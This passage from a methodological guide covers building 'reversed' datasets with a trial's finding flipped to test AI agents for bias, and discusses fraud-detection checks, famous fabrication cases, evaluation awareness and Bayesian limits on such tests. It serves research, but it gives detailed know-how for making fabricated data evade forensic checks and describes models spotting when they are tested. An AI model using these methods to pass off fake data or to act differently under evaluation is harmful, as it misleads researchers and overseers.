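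The script then runs on the reversed file. For the invented trial with its arms exchanged, it should print a risk difference of +4.0 points with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.4. Every number in the manuscript has to match this output exactly. The estimated effect has to match the target exactly only if the experimenter fixed the counts. If the program drew admissions at random, the estimate varies around the target with a standard error of 1.2 points, so an estimate of +2.5 doesn't indicate an error.

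To test the generator rather than one file, the experimenter can produce 1,000 files and count how many of their intervals contain +4. The total should be about 950, give or take 14. The experimenter has to do this before fixing the counts, because a file with exactly the target effect always passes. Karim's correspondence checks, described earlier, also belong at this stage. Zhang and Li chose their statistic in advance and recomputed it on every stored copy of the measurements, which catches an edit that missed one copy.

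### A grid of specifications

Agents won't stop at the supplied script, so the experimenter needs to know what other results they could find. To build a specification grid, the experimenter lists the reasonable options for each analysis choice and runs every combination. For example, four sets of covariates, three samples and two kinds of model make 24 specifications. The best source of options is the analyses agents actually run. Yang reconstructed agents' specifications from their code, and an experimenter can do the same with a few trial runs on the original data. The grid should also include common mistakes, such as adjusting for something that happened after treatment, because some agents will make them.

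The table shows the effect on admissions, in percentage points, under five specifications for the invented trial. The last column shows the results when a careless experimenter makes two mistakes described earlier, adding 8 points to every treated patient's risk and leaving blood pressure unchanged.

| Specification | Original | Arms exchanged | 8 points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | −4 | +4 | +4 |
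| Adjusted for age | −4 | +4 | +4 |
| Under 65 only | −3 | +3 | +5 |
| 65 and over only | −5 | +5 | +3 |
| Adjusted for final blood pressure | −1 | +1 | +7 |

The careless version passes the first check, because the main analysis gives +4. It also passes a comparison of spreads, since the estimates span 4 points in all three columns. The fault appears only when we add each reversed estimate to the original estimate from the same specification. Every sum should be zero, but in the last column the sums are 0, 0, +2, −2 and +6.

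The experimenter should also count how many specifications give a significant result in each version. If 20 of 24 do so in the original but only 14 in the reversed version, an agent that tries a few alternatives is more likely to find a nonsignificant result in the reversed version, and will reasonably call that finding fragile. Neither version has to be robust, but a flipped-outcome test needs defensible analyses to disagree to the same extent in both. Yang deliberately built datasets in which such analyses disagree, so that agents' beliefs could affect their conclusions.

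An ordinary significance test can't show whether the two files are close enough in fragility, because all 24 estimates come from the same patients and tend to move together. The experimenter can instead generate 200 pairs of files and record the difference in fragility for each pair. An average difference far from zero points to a fault in the procedure. If the average is near zero and only the chosen pair is uneven, the experimenter can pick a more even pair, as long as no agent has seen either file.

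### Training a classifier to tell the versions apart

The grid covers effects, but the files might also differ in columns that the reversal should have left alone. A *classifier two-sample test* can check for such differences. The experimenter removes the treatment, the outcome and any column that should change with them, pools the rows of both files, and labels each row with the file it came from. A classifier trains on half the rows and predicts the labels of the rest. With files of equal size, accuracy near 50% means that the classifier found no useful difference between them. The standard error of the accuracy is 0.5/√m, where m is the number of rows it predicted.

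The *propensity-score mean squared error*, or pMSE, uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its guesses. The propensity score here is the estimated probability p that a row came from the reversed file, rather than the probability that a patient got the drug. If c is the reversed file's share of the N pooled rows, then

pMSE = average of (p − c)² over all N rows.

It is 0 if the classifier gives every row the same probability and 0.25 if it separates two equal files perfectly.

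Suppose nurses often rounded patients' weights to the nearest 10, and the rebuilding procedure lost some of that rounding in the reversed file.

| Last digit of weight | Rows in original | Rows in reversed | p | (p − 0.5)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 680 | 0.459 | 0.00164 |
| 1 to 9 | 1,200 | 1,320 | 0.524 | 0.00057 |

The pMSE is (1,480 × 0.00164 + 2,520 × 0.00057)/4,000 = 0.00097. For a logistic classifier with k predictors and two independent files of equal size, chance gives about k/(4N), which here is 0.00006. The observed value is 15 times as large, so the difference is real. For more flexible classifiers, the experimenter can find the chance level by repeatedly shuffling the file labels and recalculating the pMSE.

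But someone who guesses "original" for every weight ending in 0 and "reversed" for the rest will be right only 53% of the time. An agent sees only one of the two files, and a defect this small is unlikely to affect its judgement. With large files, the test will flag many differences of this kind. It is mainly useful for showing which column to repair.

After a label swap or an outcome shift, the two files contain the same patients. A flexible classifier may learn that a certain patient belongs to the original file and then misclassify that patient's copy in the reversed file, so accuracy can fall well below 50%. Keeping both copies of each patient in the same half of the data prevents this.

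Removing the outcome column also hides any artifacts in it. The experimenter can check for these by undoing the reversal and running a second test. If the arms were exchanged, relabelling them in one file should make all the columns match, including admissions and dropout.

### The canvassing study

A classifier only compares the two versions, so it could miss that both look fake. People who investigate suspicious data have learned what to look for, often from a single famous case.

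In 2014, Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported in *Science* that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser made voters feel warmer towards gay people for more than a year. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired the study and planned to extend it, but their pilot had a notably lower response rate. When they called the survey firm they thought had done the original work, it had never heard of the project. They went back to the posted data, and within days *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) listed eight problems. *Science* retracted the paper that month. According to *Discover*, LaCour admitted lying about some aspects of the data collection but stood by the data.

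The main measure was a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. A test that compares whole distributions found no difference (p = 0.48) between the first round of answers, supposedly from voters in Los Angeles County, and answers in a 2012 national survey called CCAP. The first-round answers differed clearly from those in every other survey that Broockman and colleagues tried, and from those of the Californians within CCAP. LaCour objected that they had used the wrong CCAP variable and then manipulated it, but according to Discover, the two variables differ only in whether some missing answers count as 50.

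The later rounds looked like the first round plus random noise. The table counts answers in the control group of the second experiment.

| Answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 | 231 of 1,203 (19%) | 34 of 1,039 (3%) | 23 of 1,055 (2%) | 20 of 1,066 (2%) |
| Exactly 0 | 1 (0.1%) | 38 (4%) | 38 (4%) | 45 (4%) |

Real people often answer 50, as they did in round 1. Adding noise moves those answers off 50. It also pushes some low answers below zero, and setting those to 0 creates a cluster there. Broockman and colleagues reproduced the pattern by adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 8.4 to the CCAP answers. Thermometer answers are known to be unreliable, yet the correlation between rounds 1 and 2 was 0.97. Given someone's round 1 answer, their round 2 answer also didn't help predict their round 3 answer.

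An experimenter can run the same tests on any repeated measurement. If the trial recorded blood pressure at three visits, the second reading should help predict the third even after accounting for the first, because slow fluctuations carry over between visits. The share of round numbers should also stay about the same across visits, and values shouldn't pile up at a limit.

The match with CCAP is harder to avoid because row transformations and plasmode simulation deliberately keep real covariates. The experimenter should first search for public copies of the source data. If any exist, it is safer to generate the covariates too.

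### The odometer study

In 2012, five researchers reported that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top rather than at the bottom. One study used mileage figures from 13,488 customers of an American car insurer. Customers who signed at the top reported driving 2,400 more miles. Eight years later, a follow-up paper included the data and reported a strange difference of about 15,000 miles between the two groups' earlier odometer readings, which customers had reported long before anyone assigned them to a group. A team of anonymous researchers then examined the data, and Data Colada, a blog on research methods, published their evidence in 2021.

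The miles driven between the two readings followed a uniform distribution from 0 to 50,000, so as many people had driven 40,000 miles as 10,000 or 500. Among first cars, 1,339 had covered between 45,000 and 50,000 miles and none had covered more. Customers had supposedly written their mileage by hand, and at the first reading many gave round numbers. At the second, multiples of 100 and 1,000 were no more common than other numbers. We would expect both patterns if someone had used a spreadsheet function to add a random number up to 50,000 to each first reading.

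The first readings were suspicious too. Those for customers' first cars were split between two fonts, with 6,744 in each. Almost every reading in the first font seemed to have a twin in the second that was higher by less than 1,000 miles. All 22 customers who had four cars and whose readings were in the first font had a twin who matched on all four. None of a million simulations produced this much similarity by chance.

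Data Colada couldn't tell from the file who had fabricated the data or exactly how the difference between the groups came about. An earlier copy of the file showed the opposite effect. One author explained that he had switched the meaning of the condition labels while renaming them, and another author swapped them back, which was enough to reverse the result even though the data were fabricated.

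Several checks follow from this case:

- Plot the differences between columns as well as the columns themselves, and compare them with outside figures. The investigators used British mileage statistics.
- Count final digits separately for each column, visit and arm. The previous section explains how to repair lost rounding.
- Search for near-duplicates by sorting on rare combinations of values, such as four cars or an extreme weight. Resampling patients and adding a little noise creates exactly these twins.
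- Compare the arms on everything recorded before treatment, and make sure that the reversal didn't create a difference there.

### The eye-surgery trial

The third case began as a demonstration, described in AIScholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023), a repost of *Nature*'s news report. Researchers used GPT-4, with a tool that let it run Python, to invent a clinical trial comparing two kinds of corneal transplant in 300 eyes of 250 patients with keratoconus, a disease that deforms the cornea. The data wrongly showed that one was better. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that a real trial with 77 participants in 2010 had found similar results for both up to two years after surgery. GPT-4 had therefore produced something much like a reversed dataset, a complete file whose finding contradicts the real evidence.

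At *Nature*'s request, the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu examined the file. Many patients had names that didn't fit their recorded sex. Patients' eyesight before surgery didn't correlate with their eyesight afterwards. Too many ages ended in 7 or 8. Each column looked plausible on its own, but comparing the columns and checking the digits revealed the problems.

People disagreed about how much this demonstrated. *Nature*'s report warned that anyone could now easily invent measurements. The blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* called the report largely misleading and argued that a credible dataset is much harder to make. The eye surgeons tested this in a follow-up study, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025). They made 12 datasets with ChatGPT-4o and had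 a customized version of ChatGPT refine each one. The unrefined files contained 103 signs of fabrication, including weekend visits and miscalculated ages, according to Scimex's *Fake medical datasets created by ChatGPT are pretty hard to spot*. Taloni and colleagues found that the refined files failed only 14 of 304 statistical tests and that four of the 12 passed as authentic, though most still had at least one problem.

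This check lists the relations a specialist would expect and tests each one. First and last blood pressure should be correlated, ages should follow from birth dates, and clinics should be closed on Sundays. Data Colada describes a study of how people judge the size of coins in which shame and embarrassment had a correlation of −0.27, which nobody who works with ratings of emotions would believe. The study's data were also too similar across experiments. The coin estimates of 25 people in one experiment and 24 in another were identical, apart from the one extra person. Fixing too many totals in a rebuilt file can also make data too similar. If both arms have exactly the same mean age, weight and starting blood pressure, they match more closely than randomization would normally make them.

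### Repeated numbers, row order and metadata

*Number bunching* means that a dataset repeats particular values too often. Simonsohn (2019), in *Number-Bunching*, measures it with the average frequency,

AF = Σf² / Σf,

where f is how often each distinct value occurs. For the values 11, 15 and 15, it is (1² + 2²)/3 = 1.67. Simonsohn applied this to a study of hand sanitizer in Chinese factories, which recorded weights to a hundredth of a gram. To find the expected amount of bunching, he repeatedly shuffled the decimals among the readings, so that 52.45 might become 52.13. The real file had more bunching than all but 23 in 10,000 shuffles for one experiment, and for another the odds were below one in a million. Two comparison datasets, one real and one simulated, raised no alarm. The first two authors asked to retract the paper.

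Blood pressure readings have no decimals to shuffle, but the experimenter can still compare average frequencies between versions. In an arm of 1,000 patients with a standard deviation of 15, the average frequency is about 39 if a third of the nurses round to the nearest 10. It falls to about 20 if the readings are replaced with freshly generated whole numbers and no rounding. Adding 12 to every reading leaves it at 39 because the same clusters move to new values, so only the count of final digits reveals that change.

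Row order can also reveal an alteration. A program that generates all the treated patients first, or appends new cases at the end, leaves a pattern that sorting by patient number may not remove. The experimenter should look for any relation between row number and outcome that the original doesn't have. Some file formats also keep traces of an earlier order. An Excel workbook contains a list of its formulas in the order Excel calculates them, which can show that someone has moved a row. *Data-NoMAD* (Gordon, Samii and Su, 2025) mentions evidence of this kind against the 2012 paper on signing forms. Exporting to plain text removes both the list and the fonts.

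During development, one of Zhang and Li's agents discovered a swap from a file name stored in the header of a compressed file. Afterwards, the researchers passed every version, including the original, through one program that wrote standard headers with the timestamp set to zero. Each run took place in a folder with a random name. An experimenter should compare the two files' names, sizes, dates, column types and number formats, because a column with 1 in one version and 1.0 in the other is an easy clue to the swap.

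All these checks should also be run on the untouched source data. Gordon and colleagues warn that forensic audits raise false alarms as well as miss problems, and real files often contain something odd. If the source fails a test, the rebuilt versions should usually fail it in the same way.

### Asking whether the data look simulated

The last check uses agents themselves. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The AUC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript above a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of the three large American companies did best within its family.

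These figures describe transcripts, and models might do better or worse with data files. They also depend on the method, since questions that worked well for one model could perform near chance on another. Differences between the models that had written the real-use transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues treat performance on direct questions as an upper limit on what models would notice spontaneously, but this assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested in this setting.

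The experimenter can also search agents' reasoning and reports for unprompted remarks about fake data. Passing suspicions are worth counting separately from conclusions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that most of the tested models considered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services were simulated. A model often treated the services as real in one passage of a run and as simulated in another.

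An agent may be suspicious without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and for every model the classifier separated evaluation prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information about whether a prompt is an evaluation, but not that the models use it.

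Intuition is a poor guide to what makes an agent suspect a test. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied 12 features of their test environments and measured how often three Claude models mentioned being tested. Open threats and conflicts of goals, which they expected to matter most, changed the odds by a factor of two at most, and subtler features had effects of similar size. Adding irrelevant background material, an obvious way to make a test more lifelike, had only modest effects. So the experimenter should run agents on both the original and the reversed data and count remarks about simulated data. With 50 runs on each, 5 remarks against 15 is a clear difference, while 5 against 8 could easily be chance.

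If the counts differ, the next step is to find out why. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. A more realistic file can reduce the first kind, but better rounding won't help if agents suspect the reversed version because it shows a blood-pressure drug raising blood pressure.

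Language models can also rate realism directly, but their ratings need the same caution. Kapenekakis and colleagues had a model rate patient and household records from 1 to 5. Records from their hybrid method averaged 3.8, those from a purely statistical method 3.3, and real ones 4.4 (the paper's abstract gives 4.7). Since even real records averaged below 5, a rating means little unless real records are rated for comparison. The same small model wrote the hybrid's records and judged them, which may have biased the ratings towards its own style. It also rated one record at a time. A judge that does this would have passed most of the odometer file, because a single car driven 40,000 miles isn't unusual.

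A paired comparison is probably better. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) measures a *realism win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge shown both test and real material mistakes the test material for the real thing. Its real transcripts include some in which agents misbehave, so that the judge can't treat misbehaviour as a sign of a test. For reversed datasets, the real files should similarly include some studies with harmful or surprising results. The relevant measure is the difference in win rate between the regenerated original and the reversed version. This score is not enough on its own, since *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) tried many measures of synthetic test material for agents and concluded that no single one captures its quality.

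### Comparing with a regenerated original

No set of checks will find every artifact, so the comparison should use a regenerated original instead of the real file. Suppose agents raise an average of 4 objections to the real file, 6 to the regenerated original and 7 to the reversed dataset. Comparing the reversed dataset with the real file would give a difference of 3 objections, but 2 of these come from regenerating the data and only 1 from reversing the result. If an artifact adds the same number of objections to both regenerated files, it cancels out.

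The experimenter can measure the effect of the procedure separately by also giving the real file to some agents. Zhang and Li ran a similar test, shuffling the order of cells and genes and renaming the samples without changing the evidence. Agents gave the same answer as before 98% of the time, as often as two runs on the unchanged file agreed. Their edit was very light, and freshly generated covariates may change agents' answers more often.

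The cancellation fails when the artifact and the direction of the result interact. An agent that dislikes a finding looks harder, so it is more likely to discover that the weights have no round numbers, which gives it a legitimate reason to reject the study. The extra scrutiny is a real bias, but the artifact makes its effect look larger than it would be with real data. An artifact can also hide a real bias if it is so obvious that every agent dismisses both files as fake.

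A regenerated original can't reveal or cancel faults that exist only in the reversed version, such as values that hit the end of a scale, a causal chain that no longer makes sense, or a mismatch with a published result that the agent remembers. It also can't make the reversed finding more believable.

### Provenance records

A reversed dataset that passes all these checks is convincing fabricated research. Gordon and colleagues point out that fraudsters can learn what to avoid from every published fraud investigation, and they can learn the same from a good rebuilding procedure. The experimenter has to make sure that nobody outside the experiment mistakes the file for real data.

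A warning inside the file would reveal the reversal to the agent, so the record must be kept separately. It should include the source data, the code, the random seed, the intended effect and a hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes completely if a single reading changes. Gordon and colleagues' tool stores a separate hash for each column of a survey as soon as the researcher downloads it. Readers can later see which columns someone has altered, added or deleted, and the researcher can still remove names and addresses.

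Column hashes can also identify fabricated data. If the experimenter publishes them after the experiment, anyone who finds an unlabelled copy can look up its columns. A match identifies the file, but a missing match doesn't rule it out, because rounding or re-sorting a column changes its hash. The experimenter should therefore also delete the copies in the agents' sandboxes, keep agents from uploading the data, and add a column that marks every row as simulated to any copy that leaves the project.

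Broockman and colleagues considered whether the file behind the canvassing study might be simulated data that someone had made for a course and posted by mistake. To check, they reran the main analysis and got exactly the published estimate of 6.8 points. A reversed dataset would also pass this test, because the results in its manuscript are computed from the reversed data.

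## When the reversed finding is too improbable for a fair comparison

An agent can believe a rebuilt file is genuine and still have good reason to doubt its finding. If a trial finds that a blood-pressure drug increases hospital admissions, a careful analyst will look harder for mistakes than if it finds the usual benefit. A flipped-outcome test would count that extra effort as bias. This objection is more serious when the agent finds the reversed result more improbable.

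### How much extra scrutiny is reasonable

Bayes' rule gives the belief that an analyst should hold after seeing some evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence.

The strength of the evidence is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the strength is 20, an analyst who thought the claim as likely as not goes from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 20 to 1, or 95%. An analyst who gave the claim only a 2% chance goes from 1 to 49 to 20 to 49, or 29%. Both analysts judge the evidence equally strong, but only the first should now think the claim more likely true than not. Even the exchanged version of the invented trial, whose data favour an effect by at most 56 to 1, could raise a 2% belief in harm to only 53%.

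The analyst should also consider that the study may contain an error. Suppose a sound study gives this result 80% of the time if the claim is true and 4% of the time if it is false, which is again a ratio of 20. Suppose also that 5% of studies contain a serious error, such as reversed codes for the two arms, and that half of those give this result whether or not the claim is true.

| Explanation of the result | Claim had a 50% chance | Claim had a 2% chance |
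|---|---|---|
| The claim is true and the study is sound | 90% | 20% |
| The claim is false and the result is due to chance | 4% | 48% |
| The study contains a serious error | 6% | 32% |

If the claim had a 50% chance of being true, the analyst would have to check about 17 such studies to find one with an error. If it had a 2% chance, three would usually be enough, so an hour of checking is much more likely to find an error. People make similar inferences about testimony. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, examine how the content of a message affects trust in its source, and vice versa.

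In a flipped-outcome test, the agent usually considers one version more likely than the other. The next table uses the same assumptions, plus the assumption that the effect must go one way or the other.

| Chance of original / reversed finding beforehand | Error behind original | Error behind reversed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 1 |
| 60% / 40% | 5.0% | 7.1% | 1.4 |
| 80% / 20% | 3.9% | 12.1% | 3.1 |
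| 90% / 10% | 3.5% | 18.5% | 5.3 |
| 98% / 2% | 3.2% | 32.3% | 10 |

The comparison quickly becomes less fair as the reversed finding becomes less probable, though there is no sharp cutoff. At 60/40, an agent has little excuse for treating the versions very differently. At 90/10, an agent that runs several times as many checks on the reversed version may be doing nothing wrong. These figures assume a 5% error rate. The last ratio would be 13 with a 1% rate and 8 with a 10% rate.

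### Can the test separate bias from rational doubt?

Psychologists have argued about this since at least Koehler's *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993). In one experiment, Koehler gave science graduate students weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and asked them to judge studies of low or high quality. They gave higher ratings to studies that agreed with these beliefs, especially if the beliefs were strong. The students presumably had no stake in a fictitious issue, so a belief alone seems enough to produce the effect.

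Koehler also surveyed parapsychologists and sceptics about extrasensory perception (ESP). Each evaluated a report of a ganzfeld experiment, in which a person in mild sensory isolation tries to identify an image that someone elsewhere is looking at. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the paper, Koehler sent materials to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and 38% and 30% replied. The reports differed in their results and quality, including the method of randomization and whether the judges were blind. Both camps preferred results that matched their beliefs. The sceptics did so more strongly, but the difference was only marginally significant.

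According to Koehler's own Bayesian analysis, this pattern may be defensible, because someone confident that ESP does not exist should take a positive result as a sign that something went wrong. Koehler also presents arguments against judging science this way. He found that beliefs affected general ratings, such as overall quality, more than specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. An experimenter should therefore ask agents specific questions, because a difference in their answers is harder to justify.

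Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, call the human version of the flipped-outcome test "Outcome Switching" and argue that such designs often undermine causal inference. Reversing the finding changes how welcome it is to readers, but usually also how likely they think it is.

In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, Little (2021) proves a stronger result for one natural model of motivated belief. Every motivated reader in the model has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unmotivated reader with a different prior who ends up with identical beliefs whatever the evidence. For example, suppose a motivated reader starts at even odds but always divides the odds of an unwelcome claim by 49. After evidence of 20 to 1, this reader is at 29%, exactly like the honest sceptic who started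 at 2%. Asking both readers for their beliefs before they see the evidence won't distinguish them if the motive is already at work, because both will answer 2%.

Little's proof concerns what readers believe, so an experimenter can still look for behaviour that no Bayesian would show. Little and Nunnari (2025) do this in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* by varying the order of the evidence, which should not affect a Bayesian's final belief. They told people which party supported a real American ballot proposition, either before or after showing them reasons for or against it. People rated reasons as more persuasive when they fitted their own views or their party's position, which is the usual sign of bias. But learning the party's position first made no difference to their final beliefs.

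A second experiment did find an order effect. Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those arguing against. The gap was nearly 12% among people who knew their side from the start.

An experimenter could adapt this test by showing some agents the finding before the methods and data, and others afterwards. Agents who see the finding last must be able to go back and check for errors, since a surprising finding is a good reason to do so. Order can also matter for ordinary reasons, such as better memory for whatever came first or last, so the experimenter should look for an order effect that differs between the original and reversed versions.

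### Giving a result less weight or changing the rules

Under the Bayesian defence, an analyst may believe a surprising finding less and check it more, but may not read the same evidence differently. MacCoun makes this distinction, arguing that priors can justify different conclusions but not different estimates of how strongly the data favour a claim. Kahan, of the Cultural Cognition Project, similarly argues that readers should weigh new evidence by criteria independent of their priors.

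In the earlier example, once we include errors, the result has a probability of 78.5% if the claim is true and 6.3% if it is false, a ratio of about 12.5. That ratio is the same whether the analyst initially gave the claim a 50% or a 2% chance. Analysts can reasonably disagree about whether this study contains an error, but they should agree on how far it should move a neutral reader. An experimenter can ask agents for that figure, and the answers should match if the two versions have equally strong evidence.

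In the invented trial, an agent may check the reversed file for swapped codes and still doubt that the treatment causes harm. But it applies a double standard if it considers 1,000 patients per arm enough to show a benefit but too few to show a harm, or if it adjusts for blood pressure measured after treatment only when that shrinks an unwelcome effect.

MacCoun identifies another legitimate reason for unequal treatment. An analyst who has to accept or reject a claim needs a threshold, which should depend on the cost of each mistake:

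threshold = cost of false acceptance / (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection).

If missing a harmful drug is four times as bad as a false alarm, the analyst should act on a 20% chance of harm. If approving a useless drug is four times as bad as rejecting a useful one, the analyst should require an 80% chance of benefit. Asking agents to rate the methods rather than decide whether to approve the drug mostly avoids the need to weigh these errors against each other.

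By this standard, even Mahoney's typing error is weaker evidence of bias than it first appeared. Behaviourists who found the results improbable had a reason to read the manuscript more closely, and close readers notice more errors. An experimenter can separate searching from judging by pointing out the same flaw to every agent and asking how serious it is. The amount of searching then no longer matters, and any difference in their answers is harder to defend.

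Philosophers disagree about whether selective scrutiny is rational. Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, argues that it is, unlike the dogmatist's habit of dismissing any conflicting evidence. Dorst, in an interview with MIT News, also presents it as part of how rational people come to disagree, because they look for flaws in different places. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) replies that such scrutiny is rational only if the analyst can evaluate the counterevidence generously, and is otherwise no better than dogmatism.

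This distinction suggests testing whether an agent becomes more confident in a result after a thorough search for errors finds none. If its confidence doesn't rise, it wasn't really checking. In the example with a 2% prior, the analyst should give the claim a probability of 20% before the search and 29% after it finds no errors.

An experiment by Ditto and Lopez, which MacCoun describes, shows how people's answers to other questions can reveal a motive. Students took a test for a fictitious enzyme that was supposedly dangerous. Those who tested positive examined the test more critically and were more than twice as likely to repeat it, which is reasonable after bad news. But they also rated the disease as more common and less serious than students who tested negative did, and a surprising test result doesn't explain why they would consider the disease less serious.

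In *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi?*, Williams complains that sceptics almost universally demand different standards for ESP research, which leaves it unclear what standard the research has to meet. The experimenter can avoid this problem by having agents state what would convince them before they see which way the result goes.

### Which findings can be reversed

Contested questions, such as whether raising the minimum wage reduces hiring, are the best candidates for reversal. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) searched 10,490 published findings for cases where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. They found 1,056. The published result matched what supporters of intervention would expect in 507 of these, and what supporters of free markets would expect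 in 371. Four language models classified the findings, and two economics professors who reviewed 126 of the classifications accepted 94% and 98% of them.

However, an agent may lean clearly towards one answer to a question that divides people. When Lee and colleagues asked 20 models to predict the results, 17 did better when the true answer favoured intervention. The average gap was about 20 percentage points in healthcare but 1 point in trade. An experimenter should therefore check how the agent in use leans on each question. The best questions are those where the agent leans towards one answer but rates both as quite possible, because without a leaning neither finding would be unwelcome.

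Settled questions are unsuitable because almost nobody would believe the reversed finding, such as a study in which smoking protects against lung cancer. MacCoun cites surveys in which even most scientists funded by tobacco companies acknowledged that smoking causes the disease. A larger sample doesn't help, because it rules out chance but not the possibility that a variable was coded backwards. Suppose the claim has a one-in-a-million chance of being true and the study is so large that chance cannot explain the result. Under the earlier assumptions, an error is then about 33,000 times as likely as a true finding.

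With such a study, an agent that treats both versions alike may be making a mistake. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* suggests that students and other members of the public draw wrong conclusions from research partly because they overlook how implausible a treatment is. The experimenter can still use the file to test whether an agent accurately reports what the data show, but not to measure a double standard.

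Physically or logically impossible findings are worse still. A reversed study of electric motors might find that they put out more energy than they take in, and a reversed study of education might find that people's total years of schooling fall as they age. If the prior is zero, Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence by zero, so no dataset should persuade anyone. People disagree about what is impossible, as they do about ESP.

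Famous datasets cause problems even when the question is open. An agent may find it plausible that minimum wages reduce hiring, yet remember that a well-known study found otherwise. If the reversed file has that study's variables and sample size, the agent has strong reason to suspect that someone altered it. A language model may also have seen a popular dataset so often in training that it can recite some of the rows.

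The experimenter can test for both kinds of memory before building anything:

- Give the agent the study's title, variable names and sample size, but no data, and ask what the study found.
- Show it a few consecutive rows and ask for the next ones. Correct ages prove little, but several correct readings to the last decimal are hard to guess.
- Repeat both tests with an invented study, to see how often the agent succeeds by guessing.

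An agent that fails a test of whether it can recall the study might still recall it with a different prompt. Recalling only the headline result is enough to spoil the comparison. Unpublished data are safer, as are studies published after the model's training ended, provided the agent cannot search the web.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to choose an open question, which requires no further changes to the file. However, the result then applies only to open questions. An agent that is fair about minimum wages might still be unfair about vaccines, where its beliefs are much stronger.

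Measuring the agent's prior shows how serious the problem is. The experimenter asks fresh copies of the agent, in sessions that never mention the study, to estimate the probabilities of a benefit, a harm and no effect. The experimenter needs to word the question several ways because the answers may depend on the wording. Yang measured priors by having agents compare pairs of claims, but these comparisons only rank the claims and don't give the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs.

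With probabilities, the experimenter can calculate what an unbiased reader should conclude and compare it with the agent's answer. *Bayesian or biased?* made this comparison for people's political beliefs and found that more analytic thinkers came closer to the Bayesian benchmark. Little and Nunnari warn that nobody can calculate the benchmark without knowing how strongly the evidence favours each claim, which is rarely possible with real political information. The maker of a reversed dataset has an advantage because they wrote or estimated the data-generating process. But the calculation gives only a belief, and no formula converts a 10% prior into the right number of commands or objections. Little's result also means that the prior itself may come from a motive.

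Fictional names remove both memory and expectation. If the file calls the drug "compound K", the agent has little reason to expect a benefit, but it also has little reason to favor one, so the bias may disappear along with the prior. The agent may also guess what compound K is from the dose and the patients' diagnoses. Koehler's experiment with graduate students suggests a compromise, which is to give agents a briefing that creates a belief about the fictitious drug. Half could read that similar drugs work and half that they do harm. Each version of the trial would then contradict what half the agents had read, and the experimenter would control the strength of the belief. This measures how agents treat beliefs they have just acquired, which may differ from how they treat beliefs from training.

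A null result or a small reversal is easier to believe. An agent that puts the chance of harm at 2% might put the chance of no effect at 30%. The drawbacks, as described earlier, are unequal significance or a much larger trial.

Changing the population or dose sometimes makes both directions believable. Among frail patients over 85 whose blood pressure is already low, a blood-pressure drug might prevent strokes or cause dangerous falls. Both versions must then describe these patients, so the experimenter has to change the ages, starting pressures and admission rates to match. The finding also becomes narrower, and the agent may have no preference about it.

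The most informative remedy is to add an equally surprising result that the agent would welcome. Suppose agents run an average of 10 checks on an expected finding, 18 on a surprising unwelcome one and 16 on a surprising welcome one. Surprise then explains 6 of the 8 extra checks on the unwelcome finding, and the other 2 are evidence of a preference. This requires at least one more study, which has to match the others in design and strength of evidence. The experimenter also has to measure what the agent wants separately from what it expects, and it isn't obvious how to do that for a language model.

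Assigning the preference at random avoids this difficulty. Merola reports in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that a successful test has to manipulate people's motives directly, and argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly. With agents, the experimenter could give every agent the same reversed file and tell half that they will have to argue for the drug and half against it. The finding is equally improbable for both groups, so a difference in scrutiny must come from the assignment. However, this measures willingness to serve an assigned side, not a preference the agent already had. The manipulation may also fail. When Pate and colleagues tried motivational cues from human experiments on language models, no model's answers correlated strongly with people's.

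## What experiments on AI agents with rebuilt data have found

To test whether beliefs or wishes affect an agent's analysis, an experimenter can change the data, the labels on the data or the instructions. Each of the four experiments in this table, all from 2026, changed at least one of these, but none reversed the sign of an effect.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | True effect in the data |
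|---|---|---|
| Allen and Peterson, February | The result the user hopes for; hospitals or shops | A rise throughout |
| Miao and colleagues, July | The agent's assigned opinion; real or shuffled data | Unknown in the real data, none in the shuffled data |
| Yang, August | The name of the exposure, election or conflict; in one task, also the data-generating process | Harm in one medical process, none in the other |
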